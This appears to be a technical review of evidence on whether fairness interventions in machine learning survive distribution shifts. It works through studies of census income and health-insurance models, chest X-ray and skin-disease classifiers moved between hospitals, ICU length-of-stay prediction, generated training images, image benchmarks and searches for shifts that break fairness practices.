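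On the income task, the Californian models of Taturyan and colleagues lost part of their fairness gain on average across eleven states. This doesn't contradict the reversals on health insurance, because the task, groups and methods all differ, and an average over eleven states can hide reversals in a few of them. With both treatments, the overall rate of positive predictions also drifted below its target in states with a larger share of White residents. A fairness gap doesn't measure this drift. A lender in such a state could approve every group at the same rate and still approve too few people from each.

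### The choice of untreated model

Most practitioners would not choose a linear support vector machine for census records. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including Adult and two Folktables tasks, and tried more than 340,000 settings. They divided people into four subgroups, usually by race and sex, and measured accuracy for the worst-off subgroup and the spread in accuracy between subgroups.

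Tree ensembles with no fairness treatment matched or beat both the fairness methods and the robustness methods. Another method did best in only two cases, and neither difference was statistically significant. The trees also needed much less computation. On the largest dataset, a full search over settings took one day on an ordinary processor for one tree method and 58 days on a graphics processor for one form of distributionally robust optimization.

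Trees may still need fairness training. Equal accuracy is a different criterion from equal rates of positive decisions, and Ding and colleagues' untreated trees had a wide parity gap. Gardner and colleagues also drew their training and test records from the same source, so their results don't show how trees behave after a move to another state. Their results do show that the choice of untreated model matters. A fairness method that improves on a weak model may be no better than a strong untreated model, so a count of reversals against support vector machines may not carry over to trees.

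### Why states differ more than years

In the Folktables data, models degraded less when tested on later years than when tested on other states. Ding and colleagues trained income models on national records from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap hardly changed, with or without any of the three treatments, so a model at parity in 2014 was still at parity in 2018. Gaps in equal opportunity were similarly stable, as were parity gaps on the other four tasks.

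Ding and colleagues left the reason open. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) offer a likely explanation in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They built a benchmark called WhyShift from census and traffic records and split the drop in a model's accuracy into two parts. They isolated concept shift by comparing the source and target on the kinds of people common to both, where a different mix of inputs cannot explain a difference in outcomes. The rest of the drop comes from covariate shift.

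They found 169 pairs of source and target, mostly pairs of states, in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction says 80%.) But for public health insurance in New York, concept shift accounted for only 13% of the 6.4-point drop in accuracy between 2010 and 2017.

When income models trained in California were used in Puerto Rico, their accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and 89% of the drop came from concept shift. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was involved, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish and the records did not include English proficiency. Adding that feature reduced the drop to 2.1 points. It made no noticeable difference for models moved from California to South Dakota, so developers need to know where a model will be used to tell which features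 it is missing.

Liu and colleagues reported changes in accuracy but not in fairness gaps. The 169 pairs all had large accuracy drops, so results may differ for moves with smaller drops, and the evidence on changes over time comes from a single state and task. The evidence still weakens the case for treating a move between states as covariate shift, as Chen and colleagues do in their bounds. If the same job and education lead to different incomes in the new state, the assumption behind the bounds fails, probably most often for the moves where a developer most needs a guarantee.

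### Twenty years instead of four

A longer interval gave a less comforting result. In *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on Adult and tested them on Folktables records from 2014 and 2015. The protected attribute was sex, and they measured equalized odds as the sum of the two differences in error rates between men and women. Two of their three methods use an adversary, which works from the model's output in AdvDebias and from its internal representation of the person in LAFTR. The third, CUMA, is their own method for keeping fairness under shifts.

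| Training | Gap, 1990s data | Gap, 2014 | Gap, 2015 | Share of advantage left in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 | |
| LAFTR | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 | None |
| AdvDebias | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 47% |
| CUMA | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 60% |

LAFTR's gap was 3.5 percentage points smaller than the untreated model's at the start, but by 2015 it was 0.15 points larger, a difference too small to call a reversal. AdvDebias kept about half of its advantage over the untreated model, so Wang and colleagues overstate its decline when they write that both methods ended up almost as unfair as ordinary training. Another table in the same paper gives AdvDebias's 2015 gap as 12.4 points instead of 10.2, but even by that figure it kept about a quarter of its advantage.

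AdvDebias's gap differs by two to four points between the 2014 and 2015 surveys, even though the untreated model's gap was nearly the same in both. Wang and colleagues report the variation between training runs only for CUMA, where the standard deviation was 1.3 points over three runs on the 2015 data. If the other methods vary as much, part of the difference between the two years may be noise.

The untreated model's gap was also stable here, changing by only about one point in twenty years. Most of the change was in the treated models, whose corrections no longer fitted the data. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the corrections still worked after four years.

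One likely reason is that the income threshold stayed at $50,000 while wages and prices rose. About 24% of people with an income were above it in 1994, compared with about 37% of the people in the Folktables income task in 2018. An occupation in which few people earned more than $50,000 in 1994 could have many who did twenty years later, which is a concept shift for any model that uses occupation. The threshold changes much less in real terms over four years.

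The longer test also changes the survey. Adult comes from the Current Population Survey, a voluntary survey conducted by telephone and personal interview, while Folktables uses the American Community Survey, which is mandatory and mostly has different questions and codes. Some of the apparent effect of time may therefore come from the change of questionnaire. The two experiments also used different models, protected attributes and fairness criteria. Separating the effect of time from these other differences would require training on 1994 records and testing on later years of the same survey, with the threshold adjusted for inflation.

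Social progress does not guarantee smaller gaps either. Ding and colleagues trained separate tree models on 1994 and 2018 records, with no fairness intervention. The true positive rate was higher for White people than for Black people by 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data and 14.8 in the 2018 data.

### Equal sensitivity to a shift

CUMA, short for curvature matching, is based on the observation that two groups can have the same average loss on the source data, yet a shift can raise their losses by different amounts. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for both groups, but its curvature is 2 for the majority and 8 for the minority. Near a minimum, a shift of size d adds about half the curvature times d² to the loss. A shift of 0.2 then adds 0.04 for the majority and 0.16 for the minority.

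Wang and colleagues found that the curvature was often much larger for the minority. Computing it exactly is expensive, so they estimate it for each person x by taking a small step h in a direction v based on the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and measuring how much the gradient changes:

curvature(x) ≈ ‖gradient(x + hv) − gradient(x)‖ / |h|

They then add a penalty for the distance between the two groups' distributions of curvature. The full objective is

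classification loss − α × adversary's loss + γ × curvature distance

The adversary narrows the gap between the two groups in the source data, and the curvature term is meant to make the shift affect both groups equally. The method needs no records from the target population.

CUMA had the smallest gap in both later years of the census test, about two points below AdvDebias, but its gap still grew from 4.8 to 8.2 points. Its accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 86.1% for the untreated model. Small steps around the source records approximate modest changes in the inputs reasonably well, which is the case Wang and colleagues had in mind, but they approximate a change in what the same job pays less well.

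CUMA still depends on its adversary. On a dataset of crime rates in US neighbourhoods, with random noise added to the test records, CUMA's gap was 28.7 points and the untreated model's was 60.1. When Wang and colleagues cut the adversary's weight to a tenth, CUMA's gap rose to 66.5. Matching the curvature therefore helps only after something else has narrowed the gap on the source data.

Wang and colleagues also tested models on photographs of celebrities. The models learned to tell men from women using pictures of young people, and the protected attribute was whether annotators had labelled the person "chubby". One shift replaced the young faces with older ones, and the other reduced the image quality of the young faces through heavy compression.

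| Training | Gap, young faces | Gap, older faces | Gap, compressed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 37.4 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| AdvDebias | 33.3 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| LAFTR | 31.0 | 35.9 | 37.5 |
| CUMA | 31.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

On compressed images, the gap grew by 5.6 points for the untreated model and by 6.4 points for LAFTR, an increase that Wang and colleagues stress. LAFTR therefore kept most of its lead over the untreated model, and AdvDebias's lead increased. The losses were larger when the protected attribute was wearing glasses, with LAFTR's lead falling from 11.5 points to 6.4 on older faces and 4.4 on compressed images. Each test set had only 1,000 pictures, so differences of a few points are uncertain, but no treated model did worse than the untreated one on either attribute.

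## Medical models moved between hospitals

Census surveys ask the same questions in every state, but hospitals have their own scanners, patients and rules for labelling images, so more can change when a medical model moves to another hospital. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals often use models developed on another hospital's data, and that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices with AI, 671 of them for radiology. Yang and colleagues point out that the agency did not require developers to test a model on outside data at the time.

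Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, then tested whether the models remained fair on five other collections. The share of X-rays with each finding differs greatly among the six collections.

| Dataset | Place | X-rays | Nothing found | Fluid around lungs | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (source) | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
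| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

Each of the four findings in the table was a separate prediction task. For each task, the team trained models for four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), using six algorithms, twelve settings per algorithm and three random starts. One algorithm was ordinary training, which produces the untreated model. Two others gave more weight to small or badly served groups. DANN (domain adversarial training) uses an adversary trained to predict the patient's group from the network's internal representation of the image. CDANN does the same separately for patients with and without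 the finding. The sixth algorithm averages the network's weights during training and is not designed to improve fairness.

### Measuring missed illness and encoded groups

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often a model missed illness. In the "nothing found" task, predicting "nothing found" for an ill patient is a false positive, so the gap is the difference in false positive rates. For the three diseases, a missed case is a false negative, so the gap is the difference in false negative rates. The study compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, women with men, White patients with Black patients, and White men with Black women. On Boston data, the untreated models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the age groups.

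Yang and colleagues also measured how much each network had learned about patients' groups. They froze the part of the network that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier to predict the group from those numbers. They scored the classifier by AUROC, which for two groups is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 means the numbers carry no usable information about the group, and 1 means the classifier can use them to separate the groups perfectly.

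On Boston data, models that encoded the group more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "nothing found" by age and 0.59 for collapsed lung by sex. A network can encode a patient's sex without using it in the diagnosis, so these correlations don't establish that the encoding causes the gaps.

Fairness training worked well when models were tested on data from the hospital where they were trained. Without it, models predicting an enlarged heart had a miss rate 20 percentage points higher in one of the two age groups than in the other. Both DANN and a method that concentrates on the worst-off group could close this gap with little loss of overall AUROC. For "nothing found", however, models with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

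### Accuracy carried over, fairness often did not

Yang and colleagues then merged the five outside collections into one test set. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, they checked whether the models that did best in Boston also did best elsewhere. For accuracy, this was true in every pair. For fairness, the correlation was negative in five pairs, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. It was positive but below 0.5 in three pairs, and reasonably strong in the other eight.

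The correlation between the home gap and the outside gap ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung in White men compared with Black women. At 0.98, a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would have picked one of the fairest elsewhere. The correlation for collapsed lung is moderate, with the home gap accounting for a quarter of the variation in the outside gap. Its reported P value of 0.0044 implies that it was calculated from about 30 models. The Boston test set also had only about 5,000 X-rays of Black women. If 3.4% of them show a collapsed lung, as in the dataset overall, the group's miss rate comes from about 170 images and is uncertain by three or four percentage points.

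A negative correlation is a good reason not to choose a model by its home gap. It does not prove a reversal, because it is calculated across all the models rather than by comparing each treated model with its untreated counterpart. In this invented example, a developer trains a model with and without a fairness treatment at two learning rates.

| Model | Gap at home (points) | Gap elsewhere (points) |
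|---|---|---|
| Slow learning rate, untreated | 8 | 9 |
| Slow learning rate, treated | 2 | 8 |
| Fast learning rate, untreated | 12 | 3 |
| Fast learning rate, treated | 6 | 2 |

The treated model is fairer than the untreated one at both learning rates, at the training hospital and elsewhere. Across the four models, the fairness gap at the training hospital still has a correlation of −0.41 with the gap elsewhere, because the faster learning rate widens the gap at the training hospital and narrows it elsewhere. Learning-rate effects can also make the correlation positive even when treatment makes the model fairer at the training hospital but less fair elsewhere.

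### Fair at Stanford, unfair in Boston

Yang and colleagues used their identity for splitting a target gap on a model that went the other way, from Stanford to Boston. It predicted "nothing found", and at Stanford it wrongly cleared women and men at almost the same rate. In Boston the false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men. Taking women minus men throughout:

gap in Boston = 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points

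The paper and its preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), both give the Stanford gap as −0.1. With that sign the sum would be 3.0, so the printed figure was probably men minus women. The sign makes no practical difference here, since a gap of 0.1 points was not statistically significant in either direction. If the home gap were several points, the same error would badly misstate the effect of the shift.

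Nearly the whole Boston gap came from the shift, which harmed both sexes but women more. The model had been fair at Stanford without any fairness training, and it lost that fairness in Boston.

### Less group information, smaller gaps elsewhere

The same study contains the best evidence that a fairness-only method can help in other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested each outside collection separately, giving 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. For each algorithm, they picked the model with the smallest gap in Boston among those with acceptable accuracy, then measured its gap on the outside data. They compared this with an "oracle", the model they would have picked if they had seen the outside results in advance. On average, DANN came closest to the oracle, and clearly closer than untreated training. The untreated model had also been picked for its small gap in Boston, which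 made it a fairly strong baseline.

They also pooled the algorithms and tried eight rules for choosing a model using only Boston data. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the Boston data. A developer can apply this rule without any data from the new hospital.

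The size of the advantage matters more than the P values, which look overwhelming (about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against untreated training). That number reflects 1,000 random resamples of the results, and more resamples would have made it smaller still. A rank test on the 42 results per method could not produce a number that small. Trafton describes the advantage more modestly, reporting that adversarial methods were "slightly" fairer on new patients than methods that concentrate on the worst-off group.

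Only the Boston and Stanford data record race, so just eight of the 42 combinations involve it, all at Stanford. Some of the others are based on very few patients. VinDr has about 44 X-rays with a collapsed lung, and only 5% of its patients are over 80. Some combinations could therefore show the opposite of the average result. Yang and colleagues also set the models' cut-offs separately for each dataset, which a hospital can't do without labelled X-rays of its own.

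Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told Trafton that hospitals should evaluate any outside model on their own data, and train their own models when they have enough data.

### Finding out what changed

Yang and colleagues tested for differences between the datasets in disease rates and in the images, and every difference they tested for was statistically significant. To repair a model, a developer needs to know which of these differences matter. Schrouff and colleagues developed a way to test for each one separately.

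They first draw a causal graph of the application. For skin disease, they assume that age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and that all three affect what the photographs look like. Then they run a conditional independence test on each variable, which checks whether it differs between source and target among people who are alike in its causes. To do this, they reweight the records until the causes have the same distribution in both places, and test whether the variable's average still differs. If it does, the move has changed that variable directly.

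A model's equalized odds gap stays the same at a new hospital if the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the same group and outcome. Its demographic parity gap stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals.

Neither condition held in their dermatology test. They trained a model to recognize 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for everything else, on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on the US data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data. (This model, too, was untreated.)

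The US and Colombian data differed in everything the researchers tested. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. Even among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories had significantly different frequencies. The images also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one type of growth in women over 65, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. The model averages over a case's photographs, so its input changes even when a clinic just takes more of them.

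Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift, and most available remedies assume a simpler one. When a model is trained for fairness on source data alone, its fairness provably carries over mainly when only the mix of groups changes. One family of methods keeps only the features whose relationship to the outcome is stable, but it can't handle a change in how often each outcome occurs, and it is of little use when the features are pixels. Other methods adapt the model to each new site, but they usually need some labelled cases from that site, and they produce a separate model for every clinic.

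When there are few target records, the tests can miss a real change, so a variable that passes may still have shifted. The tests also depend on an assumed causal graph, and they can't check variables that nobody recorded.

### A reversal inside one hospital

The clearest reversal in this medical evidence occurred between units of the same Boston hospital. Schrouff and colleagues used its intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 and trained a model to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the stay would exceed three days. The source data covered 17,641 patients from general units, and the target data covered 10,442 patients from two cardiac units.

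Without fairness training, the model's accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both the general and the cardiac units. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other ages in the general units, but more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

The team then adjusted the model's outputs to equalize odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the equalized odds gap there almost to zero and the difference in accuracy from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the difference in accuracy to 11.4 points. The spread in the equalized odds gap was 0.008 before the adjustment and 0.04 after it, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Adjusting for demographic parity instead slightly increased the parity gap in the cardiac units.

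This resembles the earlier cut-off example, where a correction became harmful once the gap it was meant to close had disappeared. In the cardiac units the pattern had partly reversed, and a correction fitted to the general units probably strengthened the reversal. The causal tests showed that the mix of patients, their other illnesses and their treatments had all changed. The likely common cause of these changes is the reason for admission, which the model did not have. Schrouff and colleagues looked for features that would be safe to use under this shift and found none.

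This is one model in one hospital, and few hospitals would knowingly use a model from a general ward in a cardiac unit without checking it. But a smaller hospital with only one intensive care unit treats both kinds of patient there.

### When removing group information can help

DANN did well across hospitals, but *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a distribution shift, minimizing the information a medical model encodes about a patient's group cannot improve a well-trained model's diagnoses.

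Their proof divides an image into features that the disease causes and features that the patient's group causes. In a skin photograph, these could be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. The argument then has three steps:

1. Removing group information is *effective* only if an untreated model would have encoded it. A well-trained model encodes group features only if they help to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.
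2. Removal is *harmless* only if the remaining features predict the outcome on the test data as well as the whole image does. The group features must therefore be useless there, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. The same distribution can't be both biased and unbiased. Removal can therefore be effective and harmless only if the data change between training and use.

These methods can improve accuracy only when the distribution shifts from data with a misleading association to data without it. Moving a model between two hospitals that each have their own misleading associations doesn't guarantee an improvement.

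Jones and colleagues tested fairness training in 660 runs on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They biased one group's training data by degrading its images, removing some of its cases or changing some of its labels, and then tested on unaltered data. An adversarial method helped the disadvantaged group only when the images had been degraded and a classifier could easily tell the groups apart. It brought little benefit with the other two biases. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it made diagnosis substantially worse for both, probably because the adversary removed signs of disease along with signs of the group.

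This may explain part of DANN's success. Of the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute in the experiment, the six from chest X-rays had the most easily distinguished groups, so X-rays are close to the best case for the method. The results don't show how often the method widens a fairness gap, because Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy, and two groups can both lose accuracy without the gap between them growing. They also introduced the biases artificially, and real biases are unlikely to be so clear-cut.

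What the adversary removes also matters. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, distinguish two targets. The first, used by DANN, is a representation that looks the same in both groups overall. This leads to demographic parity, which forces errors if a disease is more common in one group. The second, used by CDANN, is a representation that looks the same in both groups among patients with the same diagnosis, which leads to equalized odds.

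On a Dutch dataset where the groups' outcome rates differed, matching the groups overall raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31, even without distribution shift. Matching them within each outcome lowered the gap to 0.03. In a test on tabular records, Parikh and colleagues trained models on data where both groups had the same outcome rate, then made the rates diverge in the test data. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with overall matching. When the groups were matched within each outcome, the equalized odds gap stayed low, at 0.05 before the rates diverged and 0.03 after, as Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on label shift predicts.

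The results for chest X-rays were different. Parikh and colleagues removed half the positive cases among women from the Stanford data, then trained and tested models on data with that imbalance.

| Finding and training | How well sex can be predicted (AUROC) | Equalized odds gap | Difference in calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in lungs, untreated | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fluid in lungs, matched overall | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
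| Fluid in lungs, matched within diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, untreated | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, matched overall | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, matched within diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In this experiment, even overall matching narrowed the equalized odds gap. Neither method removed all the information about sex. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes of such methods came from this incomplete removal, which discourages a network from relying on group features without preventing it from using real differences. This could also help explain why Yang and colleagues found the smallest missed-illness gaps at outside hospitals with DANN, even though theory favours CDANN for reducing differences in error rates. The explanation is plausible but untested across hospitals, because all the X-rays in this experiment came from Stanford.

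### Adding generated images

A developer can add examples of patients missing from the training data instead of removing information. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which learn to produce new images by gradually removing noise from random ones. They specified the diagnosis each image should show and, in some versions, the patient's group or hospital. They could then generate equal numbers of images from each group without changing how common each disease was. They trained the diagnostic model on the real and generated images together.

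The chest X-ray experiment used 201,055 images from Stanford for training and 17,723 from the NIH collection for testing. Compared with a model trained without generated images, training with them raised average AUROC over five conditions by 5.2% on the NIH images and reduced the difference between the sexes by 44.6%. The generator was not trained on any NIH images, so this is a fair test of a method that uses only source data. However, AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so equal AUROC for women and men doesn't ensure that a hospital's chosen cut-off will miss the same share of ill patients in each group.

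The gains were larger for skin disease. In one test, the real training data had at most 100 images from the under-represented sex. Adding generated images raised the share of dangerous conditions that the model detected in an Australian dataset by 63.5%, and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. However, the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia, so the method used some information about the target. A hospital could often do the same, since unlabelled images are easy to get, but the result is only weak evidence of how the method would perform in a place where the developer has no data.

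The third test used microscope slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals. Generated images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% over a plain baseline, but by only 3.2% over colour changes alone. Much of the difficulty apparently came from hospitals staining their slides differently, which the far simpler colour changes already handled. The test had only one unseen hospital, so Ktena and colleagues could not measure a gap between hospitals.

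Their comparisons also show that a method with no fairness aim can widen gaps between groups. In the dermatology experiments, a standard combination of random image alterations, used to make models more robust, improved detection of the dangerous conditions but widened the gap between the sexes. A simple fairness method, which showed the model images of the rarer sex more often during training, slightly narrowed the gap on both images from the original source and the Australian images.

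Generated images can reproduce the faults of the data used to train the generator. A generator trained on few images of older women with a certain disease may produce images of them that are too similar or inaccurate, and a diagnostic model trained on those images would learn the errors. Ktena and colleagues recommend using generated images as a supplement to collecting more real ones.

### Later tests

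More recent studies of several hospitals are narrower than the Boston experiment. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compares adversarial training, reweighting and other treatments on the Stanford and Boston X-rays, both within and across the two datasets. The method that most reduced bias for all demographic groups keeps an existing network and retrains only its final decision step, using gradient-boosted trees. It also uses active learning, in which the developer selects the most informative cases for training. The result is encouraging because the benefit held on the second hospital's data and retraining a final step takes little computation. However, the study covers only two hospitals, both American, whose data researchers in this field use most.

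Without fairness training, gaps between groups can be very large after a model moves. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tests a general-purpose X-ray model on the Spanish PadChest data, using 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. The gap in the rate of missed findings between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, the age gap was 100 points. Only 163 images showed such a tube, so this probably reflects a handful of young patients. But small samples can't explain large age gaps in 45 of 48 findings. With gaps this large, fairness training could lose most of its effect when a model is moved to Spain and still leave patients better off than no fairness training.

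## Controlled shifts in image benchmarks and generated datasets

When a model moves to another hospital, many things can change at once, so it is hard to tell what widened a fairness gap. In a controlled shift, the experimenter can change one thing, choose by how much, and repeat the test with everything else fixed.

Researchers can adjust artificial shifts, but these shifts may never occur outside the laboratory. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its artificial images with WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets whose shifts arose naturally, for example because hospitals stain tissue slides differently. Those shifts are realistic, but researchers cannot adjust them.

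### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 face images in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The 30,000 photographs come from a widely used collection of celebrity pictures, and most of the art and sketches come from web searches. The researchers hired 66 annotators to judge 42 features of each face, such as sex, race, age group, glasses and beard. At least three annotators labelled each image, the majority decided the label, and a team of five checked random samples. The annotators judged race from facial appearance alone, which is a questionable method for cartoon characters.

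Celebrity photographs, museum portraits and cartoons differ in the mix of people they show as well as in style. Lin and colleagues also found that the associations between protected attributes and other features varied substantially across these domains. Because several things changed at once, they did not isolate a single cause, even though they chose the shift.

In the fairness tests, a model had to predict whether a person was elderly (60 or over). The protected attribute was either sex or race, with race split into Black people and everyone else. To create a shift, the team held out each of the four domains in turn, trained on the other three, and averaged the results. They tested fairness-only methods, domain-generalization methods, and methods that combine both aims. The fairness-only methods included learned fair representations and adversarial training. Domain-generalization methods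 use several training domains to prepare a model for an unseen one, but don't aim for fairness. The table shows the demographic parity gap of the best method in each family.

| Family | Test images | Accuracy | Smallest gap by sex | Smallest gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-only (5 methods) | Random fifth of all four domains | 74–79% | 0.071 | 0.143 |
| Domain generalization (6, including plain training) | Domain left out of training | 88–90% | Not reported | Not reported |
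| Combined (6 methods) | Domain left out of training | 69–82% | 0.125 | 0.160 |

The fairness-only methods appear to beat the combined ones, but they took an easier test, with no shift between training and test images. The larger gaps in the last row could come from the shift, from the methods, or from both. There is also no fairness gap for an untreated model in either test, so the benchmark can't reveal a reversal. (Wang and colleagues' smaller tests on celebrity photographs did include one, and no treated model did worse.)

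Accuracy is the only measure that allows a comparison under the same shift, and the combined methods were less accurate than plain training, which was right 88.0% of the time. This comparison is of limited use because a model can be accurate while finding almost none of the elderly people. One domain-generalization method, which trains for the worst-off group, had an accuracy of 88.2% but an F1 score of only 3.75 out of 100. These figures imply that about one face in eight was elderly, so a model that called nobody elderly would be right about 88% of the time and have a demographic parity gap of zero. Unless the fairness experiments used a more balanced set of images, every fairness-only and combined method was both less accurate and, by this criterion, less fair than a model that called nobody elderly.

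The benchmark provides better evidence of how difficult the new shift is. FEDORA, the combined method with the smallest gaps, had a gap by sex of 0.125 on the unseen domains. Its gaps were 0.105 and 0.090 on two older face collections split into domains by race or by original source. The images in the new domains also differ more from each other by a statistical measure of distance. The bigger visual change coincided with a bigger gap, although the collections differ in other ways too.

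### Restyled images and many groups

Mussard and colleagues had tighter control because they made different versions of the same picture. They used style transfer, which redraws an image in the style of another while keeping its subject recognizable. Their method passes the original and a style image through a neural network, then adjusts the original's internal features to have the same mean and variance as the style image's, which takes about 0.02 seconds per image. They applied 20 styles, including painting styles and natural scenes such as clouds, to 12 collections of pictures of birds, plants, aircraft, sports and other subjects. Each collection had 20 kinds of subject, giving 400 combinations of subject and style per collection and 4,800 in all.

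Style takes the place of a protected attribute. In the simplest test, a model learns to tell two plants apart. The training set includes all the pictures of the first plant in style A but only a fraction μ of those in style B, and the reverse for the second plant. The model can then use style as a shortcut. The test set has equal numbers of each combination of plant and style, so the shortcut fails for the combinations that were rare in training. Across the tests, μ ranged from 5% to 20%, and there were 2, 4, 8 or 12 plants with the same number of styles. With 12 of each, 132 of the 144 groups are minorities.

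They compared seven training methods by accuracy in the worst group. Four use no group labels. These are plain training (the baseline), a method that retrains on the cases a first model got wrong, and two methods that balance the classes. The other three use group labels. One trains for the worst group, one gives small groups more weight, and one discards images until all groups are the same size.

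A 2022 benchmark by Idrissi and colleagues had found that simple balancing does as well as more elaborate methods, but its datasets had only two or three styles. That conclusion held up with more groups. Discarding images was often the best method, probably because it doesn't chase noisy results in tiny groups as worst-group training can. Other conclusions were less stable:

- The ranking of methods changed with both μ and the number of groups. Group labels were most useful when the minorities were rarest, and at higher values of μ all the methods did about equally well.
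- With 12 styles, no method without group labels clearly beat plain training on any of the eight collections tested.

Mussard and colleagues suggest that variety itself reduces bias, because a model trained on each plant in many styles is less likely to rely on style. This is plausible, but the results may also reflect how badly all the methods did on the harder collections, such as textures and aircraft. Accuracy in the worst group fell close to zero there when there were many groups, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

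The number of groups also affects how a developer should tune a model. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in every group, and the developer checks it on 20 images per group. The chance that at least one group scores 40% or lower is only 2% with 4 groups, but about 52% with 144. With that many groups, a developer who picks the settings with the best worst-group score is mostly choosing by chance. The team proposed using the average of the few worst groups instead. On the texture collection, once there were at least four subjects and four styles, tuning by the average of the worst three groups gave better worst-group accuracy at test time than tuning by the worst group alone. With eight of each, even tuning by ordinary accuracy did slightly better than tuning by the worst group.

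These results cover only one kind of shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but each group's appearance does not. A bird in the cloud style, for example, looks the same in training and in testing. In theory, this is the easiest case for fairness training. Style is also a crude substitute for race or sex, which affect people's records through education, work and much else. Mussard and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method can leave visible artifacts in the images.

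### Searching for a dataset on which a practice fails

Both image benchmarks fix the shift in advance. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a shift that breaks a given piece of advice, such as "remove the protected attribute before training". The search used six tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and had five steps.

1. They run an algorithm that infers a causal graph from the records, with an arrow from each variable to those it influences. The records rarely settle every arrow. On Adult, one algorithm left two arrows undecided, which gives up to four equivalent graphs. In one, sex influences occupation; in another, the arrow points the other way.
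2. For each graph, they estimate how strong each influence is and draw 1,000 versions with slightly different strengths.
3. They generate new records from these versions and discard any that lie unusually far from the original data. On Adult, about half the records from two of the three algorithms passed this check, compared with almost none from graphs with random strengths.
4. In some tests they add a label shift by raising the probability of the positive outcome. For Adult they allowed a rise of up to 0.09, based on census figures in which the share of people earning over $50,000 rose from 30% to 39% between 2015 and 2016. That is an implausibly large change for one year.
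5. They train models with and without the practice on pairs of generated datasets and compare the equal opportunity gaps. The search continues from the most divergent pair until the practice helps on one dataset and harms on the other, or until four hours have passed. Finding such a pair usually took about five minutes.

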